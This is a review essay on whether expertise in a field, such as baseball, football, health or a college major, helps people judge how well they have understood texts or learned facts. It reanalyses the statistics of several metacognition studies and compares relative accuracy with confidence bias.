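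The correlation between baseball knowledge and relative accuracy was −.076 in 2006 and about −.07 in 2009. Jee and colleagues wrote that knowledge therefore accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation in relative accuracy. The correct figure is about 0.6% (the square of −.076), which is still small enough that their conclusion holds.

The experiment gives no good reason to believe that fans are worse at ranking texts, but with 98 readers it was too small to rule out a fairly large difference. The 95% confidence interval around −.076 runs from about −.27 to .12. The best estimate is that relative accuracy falls from about .23 for someone who knows nothing about baseball to about .10 for someone who scores 40 on the knowledge test, but the interval includes anything from a drop of .45 between those two people to a rise of .2.

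The measure itself adds to the uncertainty. Some students put the texts in almost perfect order, and others in almost perfectly reversed order. Jee and colleagues were struck by this variation and called its cause an open and very interesting question. Much of it is probably luck. If every student had ordered five texts at random, the standard deviation of their correlations would have been .50, and the actual figure was .53. So a correlation based on five texts tells us very little about the student. If knowledge does affect how well people rank texts, the effect would look much weaker in these data than it really is.

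Whether expertise helps or hurts, any difference between fans and novices was too small to detect with five texts per reader. The experiment therefore does not show that the two groups are equally good at ranking texts by how well they have understood them.

### Judging the text or judging oneself

Most psychologists think that people cannot inspect their own understanding directly. As Chadwick explains in her review of the theories, if readers could do this, their judgments should predict their scores much better than they do. Readers must instead use cues, meaning any information that seems relevant, to infer how well they have understood a text.

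Some cues, such as "I know baseball" or "I am a good reader", apply equally to every text in a field. Others are specific to one text, such as having to read a sentence three times or being able to explain the argument afterwards. Familiarity with a topic falls between the two. A fan may know more about bunting than about corked bats, and could use this to predict which of two texts on those topics they would understand better, without reading either.

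General cues can produce good absolute accuracy. Since baseball knowledge correlated .61 with test scores, a fan who expected to do well only because he was a fan would usually have been right. To rank the baseball texts, he would have needed text-specific cues, or at least some sense of which topics he already knew.

According to the 1987 self-classification explanation, experts rely on a general cue and neglect what they have just read. Griffin, Jee and Wiley tested this by asking a separate group to judge the texts from their titles alone. In that group, the people who knew most about baseball were slightly overconfident, while among the students who had read the texts, the most knowledgeable were underconfident.

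If fans judged themselves only by their status as fans, reading the texts should not have changed their judgments. The contrast suggests that they also considered something in the texts, perhaps details that were less familiar than the titles had led them to expect. This evidence is indirect, however, because confidence bias depends on both predictions and scores. A difference in bias between two groups does not by itself prove that reading made anyone's predictions more cautious.

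The other test used students' ratings of how familiar they were with each topic. If readers judge their comprehension by familiarity, they should predict higher scores on the baseball topics they know better. But the correlation within each reader averaged only .07. In 1987, familiarity had correlated .63 with confidence, but that figure covered physics and music together, and students had good reason to feel more familiar with one subject than the other. The baseball topics probably differed less in familiarity, so students had less of a difference to base their predictions on. The low correlation therefore shows that familiarity had little to do with how readers' predictions varied from one baseball text to another. Readers may still have used it to judge how well they would do on the baseball texts as a whole.

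Griffin, Jee and Wiley concluded that knowledgeable readers were no more likely than others to neglect text-specific cues, and that they made better use of their familiarity with the field when predicting their overall level. The second conclusion fits the gain in absolute accuracy. The first is a convincing argument against self-classification, but it doesn't show that the fans judged individual texts well. Their relative accuracy was poor, so whatever they noticed in each text did little to help them predict which tests would go well.

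### Why the baseball texts were hard to rank

The same students were considerably better at ranking the five texts on unrelated subjects, and the average correlation between their predictions and scores was .32. The difference from the baseball texts is statistically significant when calculated from the published averages. That calculation assumes that different people read the two sets, but this probably matters little, because a person's relative accuracy on one occasion seems almost unrelated to their relative accuracy on another.

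Similarity between the texts explains the low figure on baseball better than expertise does. Expertise can't have been the main cause, because nearly half the students scored 10 or less out of 45 on the knowledge test and were not experts in any sense. In the first of two experiments on overlapping topics, psychology students who read six excerpts from one branch of their subject ranked them less accurately than students who read a more varied set.

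The second of those experiments, with 203 students, covered different subject matter. Half the students read six excerpts from a biology textbook, on topics such as how the body absorbs proteins and how chlorophyll captures light. The other half read texts on six unrelated topics, including volcanoes, antibiotics and monetary policy. Relative accuracy averaged just .09 for the biology texts and was significantly higher for the mixed set. The biology readers also predicted and got lower scores, but the difference in relative accuracy remained after the researchers allowed for this.

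The researchers asked the biology group to predict their scores twice, once immediately after each text and again after reading all six, to check whether readers of similar texts forget which title belongs to which text. The earlier predictions were hardly more accurate than the later ones (.09 against .06). The researchers suggested instead that when texts share many ideas, their content blurs together, and readers find it hard to separate their experience of one text from that of the others.

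Similarity did not affect absolute accuracy or confidence bias in either experiment. General cues can explain this. A student who thinks "I usually get about three out of five" will be equally close to their actual score whether the texts are similar or varied, because that estimate doesn't depend on how the texts differ.

The baseball texts were less alike than six excerpts on social psychology, since one was about the sound of a bat and another about a statistic. They also differed from the general texts in ways other than similarity, because Griffin, Jee and Wiley never intended the two sets to be equivalent. Similarity is therefore a likely but unproven cause of the low accuracy on baseball. The experiments on overlapping topics are better evidence because they assigned students to the text sets at random.

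This also casts doubt on the part of Glenberg and Epstein's 1987 argument that used self-classification to explain poor relative accuracy within physics and within music. Students reading biology texts show much the same weakness, though no one had chosen them for their expertise or reminded them of it. Poor relative accuracy within a single field may just result from reading a series of texts on related subjects.

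The baseball experiment gave no sign that knowledge helped readers tell the texts apart, although five texts per reader would have been too few to reveal a modest benefit. Experts might be expected to do better because they see differences within their field that newcomers miss. To a fan, for example, the tactics of bunting and the physics of a curveball have little in common.

### Children who knew more science

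Wang, Sperling and colleagues (2020) found a similar benefit of knowledge for absolute accuracy in 329 American fifth graders, aged about 11. The children took a test of science knowledge, read a science text, answered questions about it and rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers compared 157 children with high prior knowledge to 169 with low prior knowledge.

All scores and ratings ran from 0 to 1. The children with more knowledge had an absolute accuracy of .25, compared with .30 for the others (lower is better). They were also less overconfident, with a bias of .16 compared with .24. Wang and colleagues said these findings were consistent with the baseball results.

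The cause may be different, though. Adding the bias to the test score gives the average confidence in each group.

| Prior science knowledge | Average confidence | Average score | Confidence bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | .67 | .43 | .24 |
| High | .71 | .55 | .16 |

The more knowledgeable children were slightly more confident than the others, and they were less overconfident only because their scores were so much higher. In the published correlations, too, the link between knowledge and absolute accuracy disappears once test scores are held constant. So the children who knew more science had better absolute accuracy, but there is little evidence that they were better at judging themselves. Among the baseball readers, confidence rose steeply with knowledge, which reduced the bias because they had all been underconfident.

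The children were also judging answers to questions rather than making predictions about a text, so they had more information than the baseball readers did. Each child had only one text, so nobody could measure how well the children would have ranked several.

### When a subject has a reputation

Some of students' beliefs about a subject also have little to do with how much they know about it. In *Physics is Harder than Psychology (Or Is It?)*, Zimmerman, Gerson and colleagues (2007) gave short texts from several school subjects to students in junior high school, high school and college. The researchers did not measure what any individual knew, so their results concern education in general, not expertise in a field.

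In the first experiment, 96 students each read four texts, one each on biology, chemistry, physics and psychology, at a difficulty suited to their age. Relative accuracy was low at every level of schooling, with an average gamma of .25 in junior high school, −.08 in high school and .09 in college. The groups did not differ significantly, but with four texts per student, the comparison could have detected only a very large difference.

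Relative to their scores, college students were underconfident about physics and chemistry and overconfident about psychology. The younger students' confidence roughly matched their scores in biology, chemistry and physics, but they too were overconfident about psychology. The researchers suggested that students learn subjects' reputations as they move through school, and come to expect physics to be hard and psychology to be easy.

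Confidence ratings from 1 to 5 and test scores are not on the same scale, so the researchers converted both to standard scores, which express how far each value is from the sample average. But this removes any overall tendency to be overconfident or underconfident, and shows only which subjects students were more or less confident about than their scores justified. In a second experiment, with 83 students and ten texts, the researchers therefore also asked students to predict how many questions they would answer correctly. The overall pattern was similar, although the two methods disagreed in places, such as on how well junior high school students judged their understanding of the history texts.

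A subject's reputation is a general cue, like a fan's belief that he knows baseball. Such cues improve absolute accuracy only if the beliefs behind them are correct. The fan's belief is useful because it tracks his scores, but the belief that physics is hard seems to have led college students to underestimate their scores. Neither cue helps a reader judge which of two texts on the same subject he understood better.

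Zimmerman and colleagues did not rule out a more flattering explanation. Students who expect a physics text to be difficult might read it more slowly and carefully, and then do better than they had predicted. The researchers did not test this, but if it is right, underconfidence sometimes results from reading sensibly.

### Adults reading about their health

The most careful test outside baseball is in Chadwick's Lancaster University thesis. It concerns volunteers who read drafts of patient leaflets for British health services and say whether they can understand them. Chadwick wanted to know whether these judgments are useful, and whether people who know more about health make better ones.

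Chadwick's first study had 175 adults from the United Kingdom, aged 18 to 76. They read ten health texts of about 300 words and said how much of each they felt they understood, from "none of it" to "all of it". They then answered four multiple-choice questions on each text with the text in front of them, which reduced the role of memory. Chadwick measured their knowledge of health with a 16-question vocabulary test and their reading ability with questions about a passage on the life cycle of stars. To make sure that people had read the texts, she replaced 70 participants who had spent less than 30 seconds on at least one text.

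She used a statistical model, rather than a gamma for each person, to estimate how much the chance of a correct answer rises with the reader's rating, while allowing for differences between readers, texts and questions. This measure is closer to relative than to absolute accuracy, but it also reflects some differences between people, because a person who rates every text highly may also answer more questions correctly.

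Readers' judgments of their own understanding only weakly predicted whether they would answer a question correctly. In the model, readers had an 81% chance of answering correctly if they said they did not understand the text at all, and an 88% chance if they said they understood it completely. The first figure is an extrapolation, because nobody chose the lowest rating. Knowledge, measured by a short health vocabulary test, was a better predictor. Readers with the lowest score on the test had a 78% chance of answering correctly, and those with the highest score had a 93% chance.

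Knowledgeable readers' ratings were not noticeably more informative than other readers'. In the model, a one-standard-deviation increase in a rating by a reader with average knowledge raised the log odds of a correct answer by 0.13. For a reader whose knowledge was one standard deviation above average, the estimated effect was only 0.01 larger, with a 95% interval from −0.08 to 0.10. That interval is wide enough to include ratings less than half as informative as the average reader's and ratings about three quarters more informative.

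The second study, in which the questions turned out to be harder, gave a more precise estimate. The extra effect for a knowledgeable reader was 0.03, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.08. This makes it unlikely that knowledge makes such judgments much worse, and the estimate slightly favors a benefit. Chadwick concluded that background knowledge did not reliably influence accuracy. However, her participants were members of the public, and a high score on a vocabulary test does not show that someone has the expertise of a nurse or a doctor.

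The texts in the first study were also easy for most people, who answered 78% of the questions correctly and mostly said they had understood "a lot" or "all" of what they read. Like the advanced physics students in 1987, they may therefore have had few differences in understanding to notice.

Chadwick's readers differed very little in how well their ratings predicted their answers. This surprised her, because earlier researchers had reported that some people judge their comprehension almost perfectly while others get it almost exactly backwards. She pointed out that such uniformity is hard to explain if each reader picks different cues, and suggested that most people may rely on the same main source of information. Her result fits the calculation for the baseball texts, where chance could account for most of the apparent variation between readers. If readers really are this alike, there is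 little variation in relative accuracy for knowledge of the field to explain.

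## Students learning facts in subjects they know well and badly

Texts take a long time to read, so most studies of readers collected only a handful of predictions from each person. Memory researchers can collect a hundred in one session by asking people to learn single facts. They can then compare each person's predictions across many subjects, from the one they know best to the one they know least.

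The psychologists Lindzi Shanks and Michael Serra wondered whether students with several exams in the same week judge what they have learned by how well they know each subject in general, and then use that judgment to decide what to study next.

### Ten subjects in order of knowledge

In *Domain Familiarity as a Cue for Judgments of Learning* (2014), Shanks and Serra had college students rank ten subjects, including chemistry, history, business and the performing arts, from best known to least known. The students then studied ten facts per subject that the researchers had adapted from undergraduate textbooks. One biology fact was that karyokinesis is the division of the nucleus during the cell cycle. After each fact, the students gave a judgment of learning from 0% to 100%. After studying all 100 facts, they typed answers to 100 questions.

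No one in this experiment was an expert by training. The closest equivalent was a student answering questions on the subject she had ranked first. The ranking measures only relative domain familiarity, so a student who knew little about any of the ten subjects still had to rank one first.

Students ranked subjects by how well they knew them. They remembered more facts from the subjects they ranked higher, and predicted that they would. They were overconfident in general, and most overconfident about the subjects they knew best, because their predictions rose more steeply with rank than their recall did. Shanks and Serra call the difference between predicted and actual recall absolute accuracy, but it is confidence bias, because it shows whether students predicted too much or too little.

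A common statistical explanation for this kind of bias does not fit these results. People's predictions tend to stay near the middle of the scale, so they are too high when scores are low and too low when scores are high. If that explained the bias, students would have been most overconfident in the subjects they knew least, but the opposite happened.

### A warning, a change of order and a change of sequence

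Serra and Shanks ran four further studies, with 460 students in all, to look for the cause (*Blocked Presentation Leads Participants to Overutilize Domain Familiarity as a Cue*). Students predicted that they would answer about half the questions but answered about a quarter.

The first study tested whether students were deliberately applying a belief such as "I know biology, so I will remember this". Just before they began, half of the 100 students read a warning that people tend to judge each fact by how well they know the subject, and were asked to concentrate on the single fact instead. The warning had no detectable effect. The trend in bias from the worst-known to the best-known subject had a partial eta squared of .154 with the warning and .162 without it. This effect size runs from 0 to 1 and is large when most students show the same trend. By a rough calculation from the published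 statistics, bias was about ten percentage points higher for the best-known subject than for the least-known one.

This makes it less likely that students were deliberately using a rule, but does not rule it out. They took part online for course credit and may not have kept a single paragraph of advice in mind through 100 facts.

In the second study, half of the 100 students ranked the subjects at the start, as before, and the other half ranked them after the test. The trend was strong among those who ranked first (.313) and close to zero among those who ranked last (.013). The overall test for a difference between the groups was not significant (*p* = .187), but a narrower test comparing the two straight-line trends was (*p* = .040). Serra and Shanks treated this as no difference, and they write in their abstract that the order of the tasks did not alter the pattern, which is a firmer claim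 than the data allow. Ranking the subjects first may well have reminded students of what they were good at. But students who ranked last had already taken the test, and might have moved a subject up the list because they had just done well on it. That would tie the rankings more closely to recall and hide some of the bias.

The third study, which produced the clearest result, varied the order of the facts. In the earlier studies, students had studied the facts in blocks, with all ten biology facts together and then all ten from another subject. In the third, half of the 100 students studied the 100 facts in blocks and half studied them in a random order. The trend in bias was .299 in the blocked group and .001 in the random-order group, and this time the difference was significant.

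Mixing the subjects made no detectable difference to average bias or recall. Students in the mixed group still predicted better results in the subjects they knew better, but their predictions rose no faster than their recall, so they were about equally overconfident in every subject.

In the fourth study, each of 160 students learned 20 facts from only one subject, which they had ranked first, fourth, seventh or tenth. Bias did not differ between the four groups. Serra and Shanks count this as further support for the role of blocking, but the evidence is weak because the study compared different students, who vary a lot in confidence, instead of comparing each student's results across subjects. If the true difference between the best-known and least-known subjects was about ten points, as in the first study, this design had only about an even chance of detecting it.

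Blocking therefore seems to be part of the cause, but nobody has shown how it works. Serra and Shanks suggest that a run of facts from one subject feels easy to take in, especially when students can compare it with a run from another subject, and that students mistake this ease for learning. They base this idea on research into how people learn categories, and none of the four studies measured how easy the facts felt. They also suggest, again without testing it, that blocking might change how students turn a feeling of confidence into a percentage. Blocking may not be enough by itself, since the students who ranked the subjects last had also studied in blocks.

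The researchers admit that the pattern may be rare, because it appeared only when people studied several subjects in blocks, one after another. But many students study this way before exams. If they behave as the participants did, they will overestimate themselves most in the subjects where they could do best, and may stop studying those too soon.

### No sign that students sort facts better in their best subjects

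Within every subject, the students' relative accuracy was better than chance. It did not rise or fall with the student's ranking in any of the four 2023 studies, and blocking did not affect it.

This test is more sensitive than the baseball experiment, which could have missed a large drop in relative accuracy among the keenest fans. By a rough calculation, each of the first three studies had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of .13 in gamma between a student's best-known and least-known subjects.

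The 2014 data were less clear. Gamma cannot be calculated for a student who remembers none of the facts from a subject, and only 10 of the 50 students in the first experiment had a gamma for all ten subjects. Those ten showed no significant trend. Serra and Shanks later reanalyzed the data, entering a zero for every missing gamma to include all 50 students. Relative accuracy then appeared higher in the subjects students knew better. This result did not recur in the four new studies, which used the same method, so the researchers concluded that it might have been due to chance.

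They justify the zeros by saying that a zero and a missing value convey the same information, which isn't quite right. A gamma of zero means that a student's predictions were useless, but when gamma is missing, nobody can tell whether they were. Missing values are also likely to be more common in badly known subjects. A student with a 15% chance of remembering each fact will forget all ten about 20% of the time, while a student with a 35% chance will do so about 1% of the time. The zeros would then lower the average for the least-known subjects and make the best-known ones look better by comparison. This could have produced the trend in the 2014 data, and it could have hidden a small disadvantage for well-known subjects in the later studies.

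### Invented facts about football and cooking

Witherby, Carpenter and Smith (2023), in *Exploring the relationship between prior knowledge and metacognitive monitoring accuracy*, found a disadvantage of that kind when they compared people who knew different amounts about the same subject. In four experiments, students took tests of their knowledge of American football and cooking, learned new facts from those fields and then answered questions about them. The experts here were students who scored high on the knowledge test.

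The facts were invented so that even a devoted fan could not already know them. One was that the Super Bowl trophy costs $65,000, and another was that the Lamar Hunt trophy is named after a former owner of the New York Jets.

In the first three experiments, students predicted how likely they were to remember each fact. Students who knew more about the field made predictions with worse relative accuracy. In the second and third experiments, students also rated their confidence in each answer after giving it, and the accuracy of these postdictions was unrelated to their knowledge of the field. The physics students in the 1987 study had shown the same pattern.

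Witherby and colleagues found that the knowledgeable students' errors came from remembering many of the facts they had rated lowest. Self-classification would instead suggest that they were too confident about facts they went on to forget. Their lowest ratings did not always mean that they expected to forget, however. As Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Good Learners Are Poor Monitors*, some knowledgeable students gave no rating below 50 or even 80 on the 100-point scale, while others went down to 0. The fourth experiment therefore asked students to say yes or no to whether they would remember each fact. The result was the same, with knowledgeable students remembering many of the facts they had said they would forget.

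An example with invented numbers shows how this lowers relative accuracy. Two students each study 20 facts, and each predicts she will remember 10 and forget 10.

| Student | Remembered of the 10 she expected to remember | Remembered of the 10 she expected to forget | Gamma | Confidence bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows little about football | 5 | 1 | .80 | +20 points |
| Knows a lot about football | 7 | 5 | .40 | −10 points |

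The knowledgeable student remembers twice as many facts, and her overall prediction is closer to her result. But her predictions are much worse at distinguishing the facts she remembers from the ones she forgets, because she remembers half of the facts she expected to forget.

Witherby and colleagues identified which predictions go wrong, but not why knowledgeable students misjudge those facts. One possibility is that the facts surprised them. A football fan who knows that Lamar Hunt owned the Kansas City Chiefs may expect to confuse the invented claim with the real one, but then remember it because it was so odd. A newcomer would have no such reaction. This is a guess, and it would apply only to facts that contradict something the fan already knows.

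### People who are good at memorizing

Hu and colleagues tested several explanations more thoroughly, but for a different kind of expert. Their "expert learners" remember a lot of whatever they study, whether or not they know the field. The researchers reanalyzed 43 experiments with 2,406 participants, mostly on word lists and word pairs, and found that people who remembered more had slightly worse relative accuracy. The correlation was −.10, which accounts for only about 1% of the differences in relative accuracy between people.

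The researchers first checked whether memory and prediction accuracy were correlated only because they had used the same test scores to measure both. In a simulation of 1,000 participants, no such correlation appeared. They then checked whether good learners give high ratings to everything, which would leave little variation in their predictions. The correlation between memory and the spread of a person's ratings was −.04 and not significant. Their analysis did support the explanation from the football and cooking experiments, because good learners remembered many items they had rated low.

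A new experiment measured the two abilities separately. In it, 102 adults aged 18 to 23 studied 30 paintings and answered questions about them. They also learned Swahili words and predicted which ones they would remember. Those who remembered more about the paintings tended to be worse at predicting their memory for the words (a correlation of −.23), so the result does not depend on using one test to measure both abilities.

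In a last experiment with 481 people, whether good learners judged their memory more accurately depended on the measure. The quarter who remembered the fewest Swahili words overestimated their scores by 32 percentage points, while the quarter who remembered the most underestimated theirs by 13, so the good learners had a smaller confidence bias. But people who remembered more words tended to be worse at telling which words they would remember. The correlation between memory and gamma, the measure of this relative accuracy, was −.27.

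These results are only indirect evidence about domain knowledge. If students who know a lot about football also tend to have good memories, some of the disadvantage that Witherby and colleagues found could come from their memory rather than their knowledge of football. The support for the explanation is also weaker than it looks, because gamma is calculated partly from the items that people rated low and then remembered, so remembering more of them lowers gamma almost by definition.

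### Soccer fans from seven to eighty

Löffler's 2016 dissertation on how people of different ages monitor their memory, *Die Entwicklung des prozeduralen Metagedächtnisses über die Lebensspanne*, found a more favorable result for experts. Her participants were 160 Germans in four age groups, from primary school pupils to people as old as 80. She used a short test of soccer knowledge to divide them into experts and novices.

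Everyone learned 22 pairs of words connected with soccer. Half the pairs were related in meaning, such as "field" and "stadium", and half were not, such as "winner" and "pass". Participants judged each pair three times on a seven-point scale. Before studying, they rated how easy it would be to learn. After studying, they predicted whether they would remember it, and after the test they rated their confidence in their answer.

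The table gives the average gamma for the predictions after studying and for the postdictions.

| Age group | Predictions, experts | Predictions, novices | Postdictions, experts | Postdictions, novices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third graders | .66 | .66 | .91 | .82 |
| Adolescents | .85 | .76 | .98 | .92 |
| Younger adults | .83 | .67 | .96 | .88 |
| Older adults | .78 | .77 | .89 | .86 |

Experts and novices did not differ significantly in how accurately they predicted which pairs they would remember. Averaged over the four age groups, experts' gamma was about .07 higher, with a rough 95% interval from −.02 to .15. This is consistent with a moderate advantage for experts but with hardly any disadvantage. Experts' postdictions were significantly more accurate than novices'. The results stayed the same when Löffler left out people with middling scores on the soccer test.

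Knowledge was associated with worse predictions in the football and cooking experiments, and with better postdictions in the soccer experiment. It made no difference to postdictions in football and cooking, or to predictions in soccer. The soccer advantage was small, with experts putting about 97 of every 100 pairs of answers in the right order and novices about 94.

Löffler also concluded that experts tend to be too optimistic, because they gave higher ratings than novices whether their answers turned out to be right or wrong. But in the three younger groups the experts remembered considerably more, so their higher ratings were partly justified. The best evidence for undue optimism comes from the older adults. Experts and novices in that group both remembered 40% of the pairs, but the experts had expected the pairs to be easier than the novices had before studying them. For example, the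 experts gave an average rating of 4.88 to the pairs they later got wrong, compared with 4.40 for the novices.

Löffler had expected experts' optimism to be strongest in old age because of an earlier study. *What You Know Can Hurt You* (Toth, Daniels and Solinger, 2011) compared how younger and older adults judged their learning of material they knew more or less about. People generally gave higher judgments of learning to the material they knew better. In Löffler's summary, older adults were more likely than younger ones to overestimate themselves in the field they knew. She describes this as a finding about relative accuracy, but overestimation is a confidence bias. In her own experiment, the experts' ratings were not raised any more among older people than among younger ones.

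Her participants also knew that the study compared soccer experts with novices. She acknowledges that this could have led them to associate knowing the game with doing well on the test, which is a form of self-classification.

### Learning a skill at the chessboard

Chess players seem to benefit more from what they know. *Improving metacomprehension accuracy and self-regulation in cognitive skill acquisition* (De Bruin, Rikers and Schmidt, 2007) compared novices with more experienced players in a study of whether instructions that help people learn word pairs and texts also help them acquire a skill. Löffler cites it, along with a study by Nietfeld and Schraw, as evidence that experts make more accurate judgments of learning and postdictions than novices. She does not specify whether she means relative or absolute accuracy, so the result is hard to compare with the others.

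The expert advantage in chess has a plausible explanation. *Fostering Expert Learning Strategies in Novices*, an earlier dissertation on teaching chess to complete beginners (de Bruin, 2006), describes the argument that beginners have little attention left to monitor their own learning until the rules become automatic. Learning a single fact about football doesn't take up a newcomer's attention in this way, so the expert has less of an advantage there. A chess player can also see a plan fail on the board, whereas someone who has memorized a fact gets no sign of whether they will still remember it at the test.

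### Why the results differ

No experiment has varied these conditions side by side, so the reasons for the disagreement remain largely untested. One promising explanation is that some studies used real facts and others used invented ones. A student who already knew the word "karyokinesis" could confidently predict a right answer and then give it without having learned anything. Well-known subjects contain more facts like this, which would raise relative accuracy in those subjects. This could have offset a real disadvantage in the studies by Serra and Shanks, which used facts from textbooks. The disadvantage appeared in the football and cooking experiments, which used invented facts that no one could have known beforehand. A direct test would give the same people both real and invented facts from the same field.

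Studies in which each student ranks subjects by how well she knows them are a better test of what knowledge does than studies that compare different people. A student who ranks history first and chemistry last has the same memory and the same habits with a percentage scale in both, while football fans and people who never watch the game may differ in many ways besides their knowledge of football. The weakness of the ranking studies is that the gap in knowledge may be small, since a first-year student often knows her best subject only a little better than the rest.

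Students' rankings and predictions also both reflect what they believe about themselves. A student who wrongly thinks she knows psychology will rank it high, predict high scores in it, and then score lower than she predicted. Predictions should therefore follow self-rankings more closely than scores do, which would look like overconfidence in the best-known subjects. With a knowledge test, predictions can instead follow knowledge less closely than scores do, as they did by a small margin in the baseball experiment. But self-ranking can't fully explain the apparent overconfidence, because the students who studied the facts in a mixed order had also ranked themselves and didn't show it.

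Serra and Shanks see no obvious reason why knowledge should affect judgments of memory and of comprehension differently. But people judged themselves far more accurately, as measured by gamma, on the soccer word pairs than on the baseball texts. It is easier to detect that experts judge themselves less accurately than novices when novices do so well. With texts, nearly everyone's accuracy is close to chance, so a similar disadvantage for experts could go unnoticed.

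The test format can also bias the comparison. Hu and colleagues point out that weaker learners guess more often on multiple-choice tests. Lucky guesses make predictions look less accurate than they were, so these tests make more knowledgeable people look like better judges of themselves. Most of the studies that asked people to recall the answer avoid this problem. Guessing may have contributed to the slight advantage for knowledgeable readers in Chadwick's second study of health texts, which used multiple-choice questions. It cannot explain the decline among the physics students, because their true/false questions should have favored those who had taken more courses.

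## People asked to explain topics from their own field

The football and cooking experiments tested memory for single facts. People can remember many facts about a field without being able to explain how anything in it works, and they may not notice this until they try.

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil built an experiment around that discovery. *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024) describes the procedure. Participants first learned to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. They then rated their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step explanation with no gaps in the chain of causes. They then answered a question that required understanding the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their own understanding again.

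People rated their understanding lower after explaining than before, a drop psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. A later team calculated from two of the original studies that the drop was about half a standard deviation (Cohen's *d* of 0.49). If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating from before explaining would be higher than one from after about 64% of the time. Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of movie plots, procedures such as cooking pasta, or facts such as national capitals.

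The usual explanation is that people mistake recognizing the general features of something for being able to explain it. Someone who knows which natural disasters are linked to climate change may assume they also understand what greenhouse gases do to infrared light.

### Familiar topics and college majors

Fisher and Keil (2016), in *The Curse of Expertise*, asked whether people who know more about a topic are better at judging how well they can explain it. They distinguished passive expertise, which people pick up from everyday life, from formal expertise, which comes from study. Their formal experts were people with a bachelor's degree, thinking about topics from their college major. Few people would call a former physics major an expert on physics, but she has studied far more of it than most of the students in the 1987 experiment.

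Across the experiments, expertise made people more confident that they could explain things. When they wrote full explanations, they were surprised at how limited their understanding was.

In the first experiment, which covered familiar topics, the accuracy of people's self-ratings depended on their education, and those with more education judged themselves accurately. Gaviria and Corredor report that graduates did not overestimate their ability to explain everyday topics such as WiFi and birth control devices.

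In the second experiment, people with more education considered topics related to their major, such as the laws of thermodynamics or object-oriented programming. They overestimated how well they understood these topics, even though education had been associated with accurate self-ratings on everyday topics.

Fisher and Keil looked for the cause in a third experiment and concluded that people fail to recognize how much detail they have forgotten. A physics graduate may remember that she once understood why heat flows from hot objects to cold ones, and rate her current understanding on that basis. She discovers that she has forgotten the steps of the argument only when she starts writing the explanation.

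### What a lower second rating means

The measure in these experiments is a difference between two self-ratings:

Size of the illusion = rating before explaining − rating after explaining

This measure resembles confidence bias, except that it compares a person's first judgment with their own second judgment instead of a test score. It does not measure relative accuracy, so we cannot tell from the results whether physics graduates know which physics topics they can explain best.

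The drop in people's self-ratings after explaining a topic can also differ from their confidence bias. Suppose Anna and Ben, who both majored in physics, rate their understanding of the second law of thermodynamics on a seven-point scale before and after writing an explanation of it, and a physicist marks the explanations on the same scale. Anna rates herself 5 before writing and 3 afterwards, and the physicist gives her a 5. Ben rates himself 5 both times, and the physicist gives him a 2. Anna's drop makes it look as if she started with an illusion of two points, but her first rating matched the physicist's mark. Ben overestimated himself by three points, and his ratings didn't drop at all.

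People like Anna may be especially common among those explaining topics from their own field, because experts tend to expect more of an explanation. Someone with less training may be satisfied with three vague sentences. Some of the drop in ratings could then come from experts applying a stricter standard the second time. Expertise also raised confidence, and confident people's ratings have more room to drop on a seven-point scale.

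Trying to explain one topic can lower people's ratings of their knowledge of another. In *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who had tried to explain how a zipper works said afterwards that they knew less about how snow forms, though they had learned nothing about their knowledge of snow. The failed explanation seems to have made them feel less knowledgeable in general, so a drop in self-rating does not measure a gap in one particular piece of knowledge.

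The two ratings may also measure different things. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to use a device with knowing how its parts produce what it does. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to connect a phone to it, not learn about radio waves. This confusion could account for some of the drop in ratings for everyday devices. It is a less plausible explanation for the laws of thermodynamics, which few people use in daily life. But a programmer who uses object-oriented programming every day might well base her first rating on her skill at using it and her second on her ability to explain it.

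Gaviria and Corredor proposed a social reason for the results on college majors. People may rate their understanding by what they think they ought to know, and a physics graduate ought to know thermodynamics. The evidence for this explanation is mixed. In the pair's earlier studies, the illusion was larger for topics that people considered more desirable to understand. But when the researchers tested the idea again with 255 college students, using events from the students' national history, desirability had no direct effect on the illusion. Neither did occupying students with a memory task while they made their first ratings.

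None of these objections fully explains why educated people lowered their ratings for topics from their major but not for everyday ones. If writing any explanation made people feel ignorant, ratings should have dropped for both kinds of topic. However, the topics may have differed in difficulty. The second law of thermodynamics may be harder to explain satisfactorily than a birth control device, and people who expected to do well would then be more disappointed.

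Forgetting best explains the pattern, but this explanation applies to people whose training has lapsed, which limits what we can learn from the pattern about experts who still use theirs. A physicist who teaches thermodynamics every year keeps finding out which steps she has forgotten, so she should overestimate her understanding less than someone who took the course twenty years ago and now works in insurance.

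Another difference is that Fisher and Keil's graduates judged knowledge they had acquired years earlier, while people in the reading experiments predicted how well they would do on a text they had just finished. Overestimating old knowledge could lead people to overestimate how well they have understood a text. A former physics student who reads a technical article might assume she can fill in the steps the writer has skipped, and so believe she has followed it. But this is a guess, since Fisher and Keil's experiments involved explaining a topic, not reading about it.

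### Feeling expert and being expert

If graduates overestimate themselves because they remember having known more, the error comes from how knowledgeable they feel, not from what they still know. Two older lines of research examined that feeling directly.

In *Overconfidence in Ignorant Experts* (1981), James Bradley reported that the higher people ranked their own knowledge of a subject, the more confident they were in their wrong answers. These "experts" had classified themselves, as had the students who ranked ten subjects in the studies described earlier. Other studies used a knowledge test instead.

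Bradley's result sounds worse for experts than it is, because confidence in wrong answers is only one part of how well people judge their own knowledge. For example, a student might answer ten history questions and ten chemistry questions. In history, her best subject, she gets eight right, and is on average 90% confident in her right answers and 80% confident in her wrong ones. In chemistry, she gets five right and is 60% confident in every answer. She is much more confident in her mistakes about history, but her confidence bias is slightly smaller in that subject (+8 points, compared with +10). Her confidence also helps to distinguish right answers from wrong ones in history, but not in chemistry.

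Her confidence when she is wrong still matters to anyone who relies on her. A friend who hears her hesitate over chemistry will look up the answer, but will have little warning of her two mistakes about history, because she sounds sure of them.

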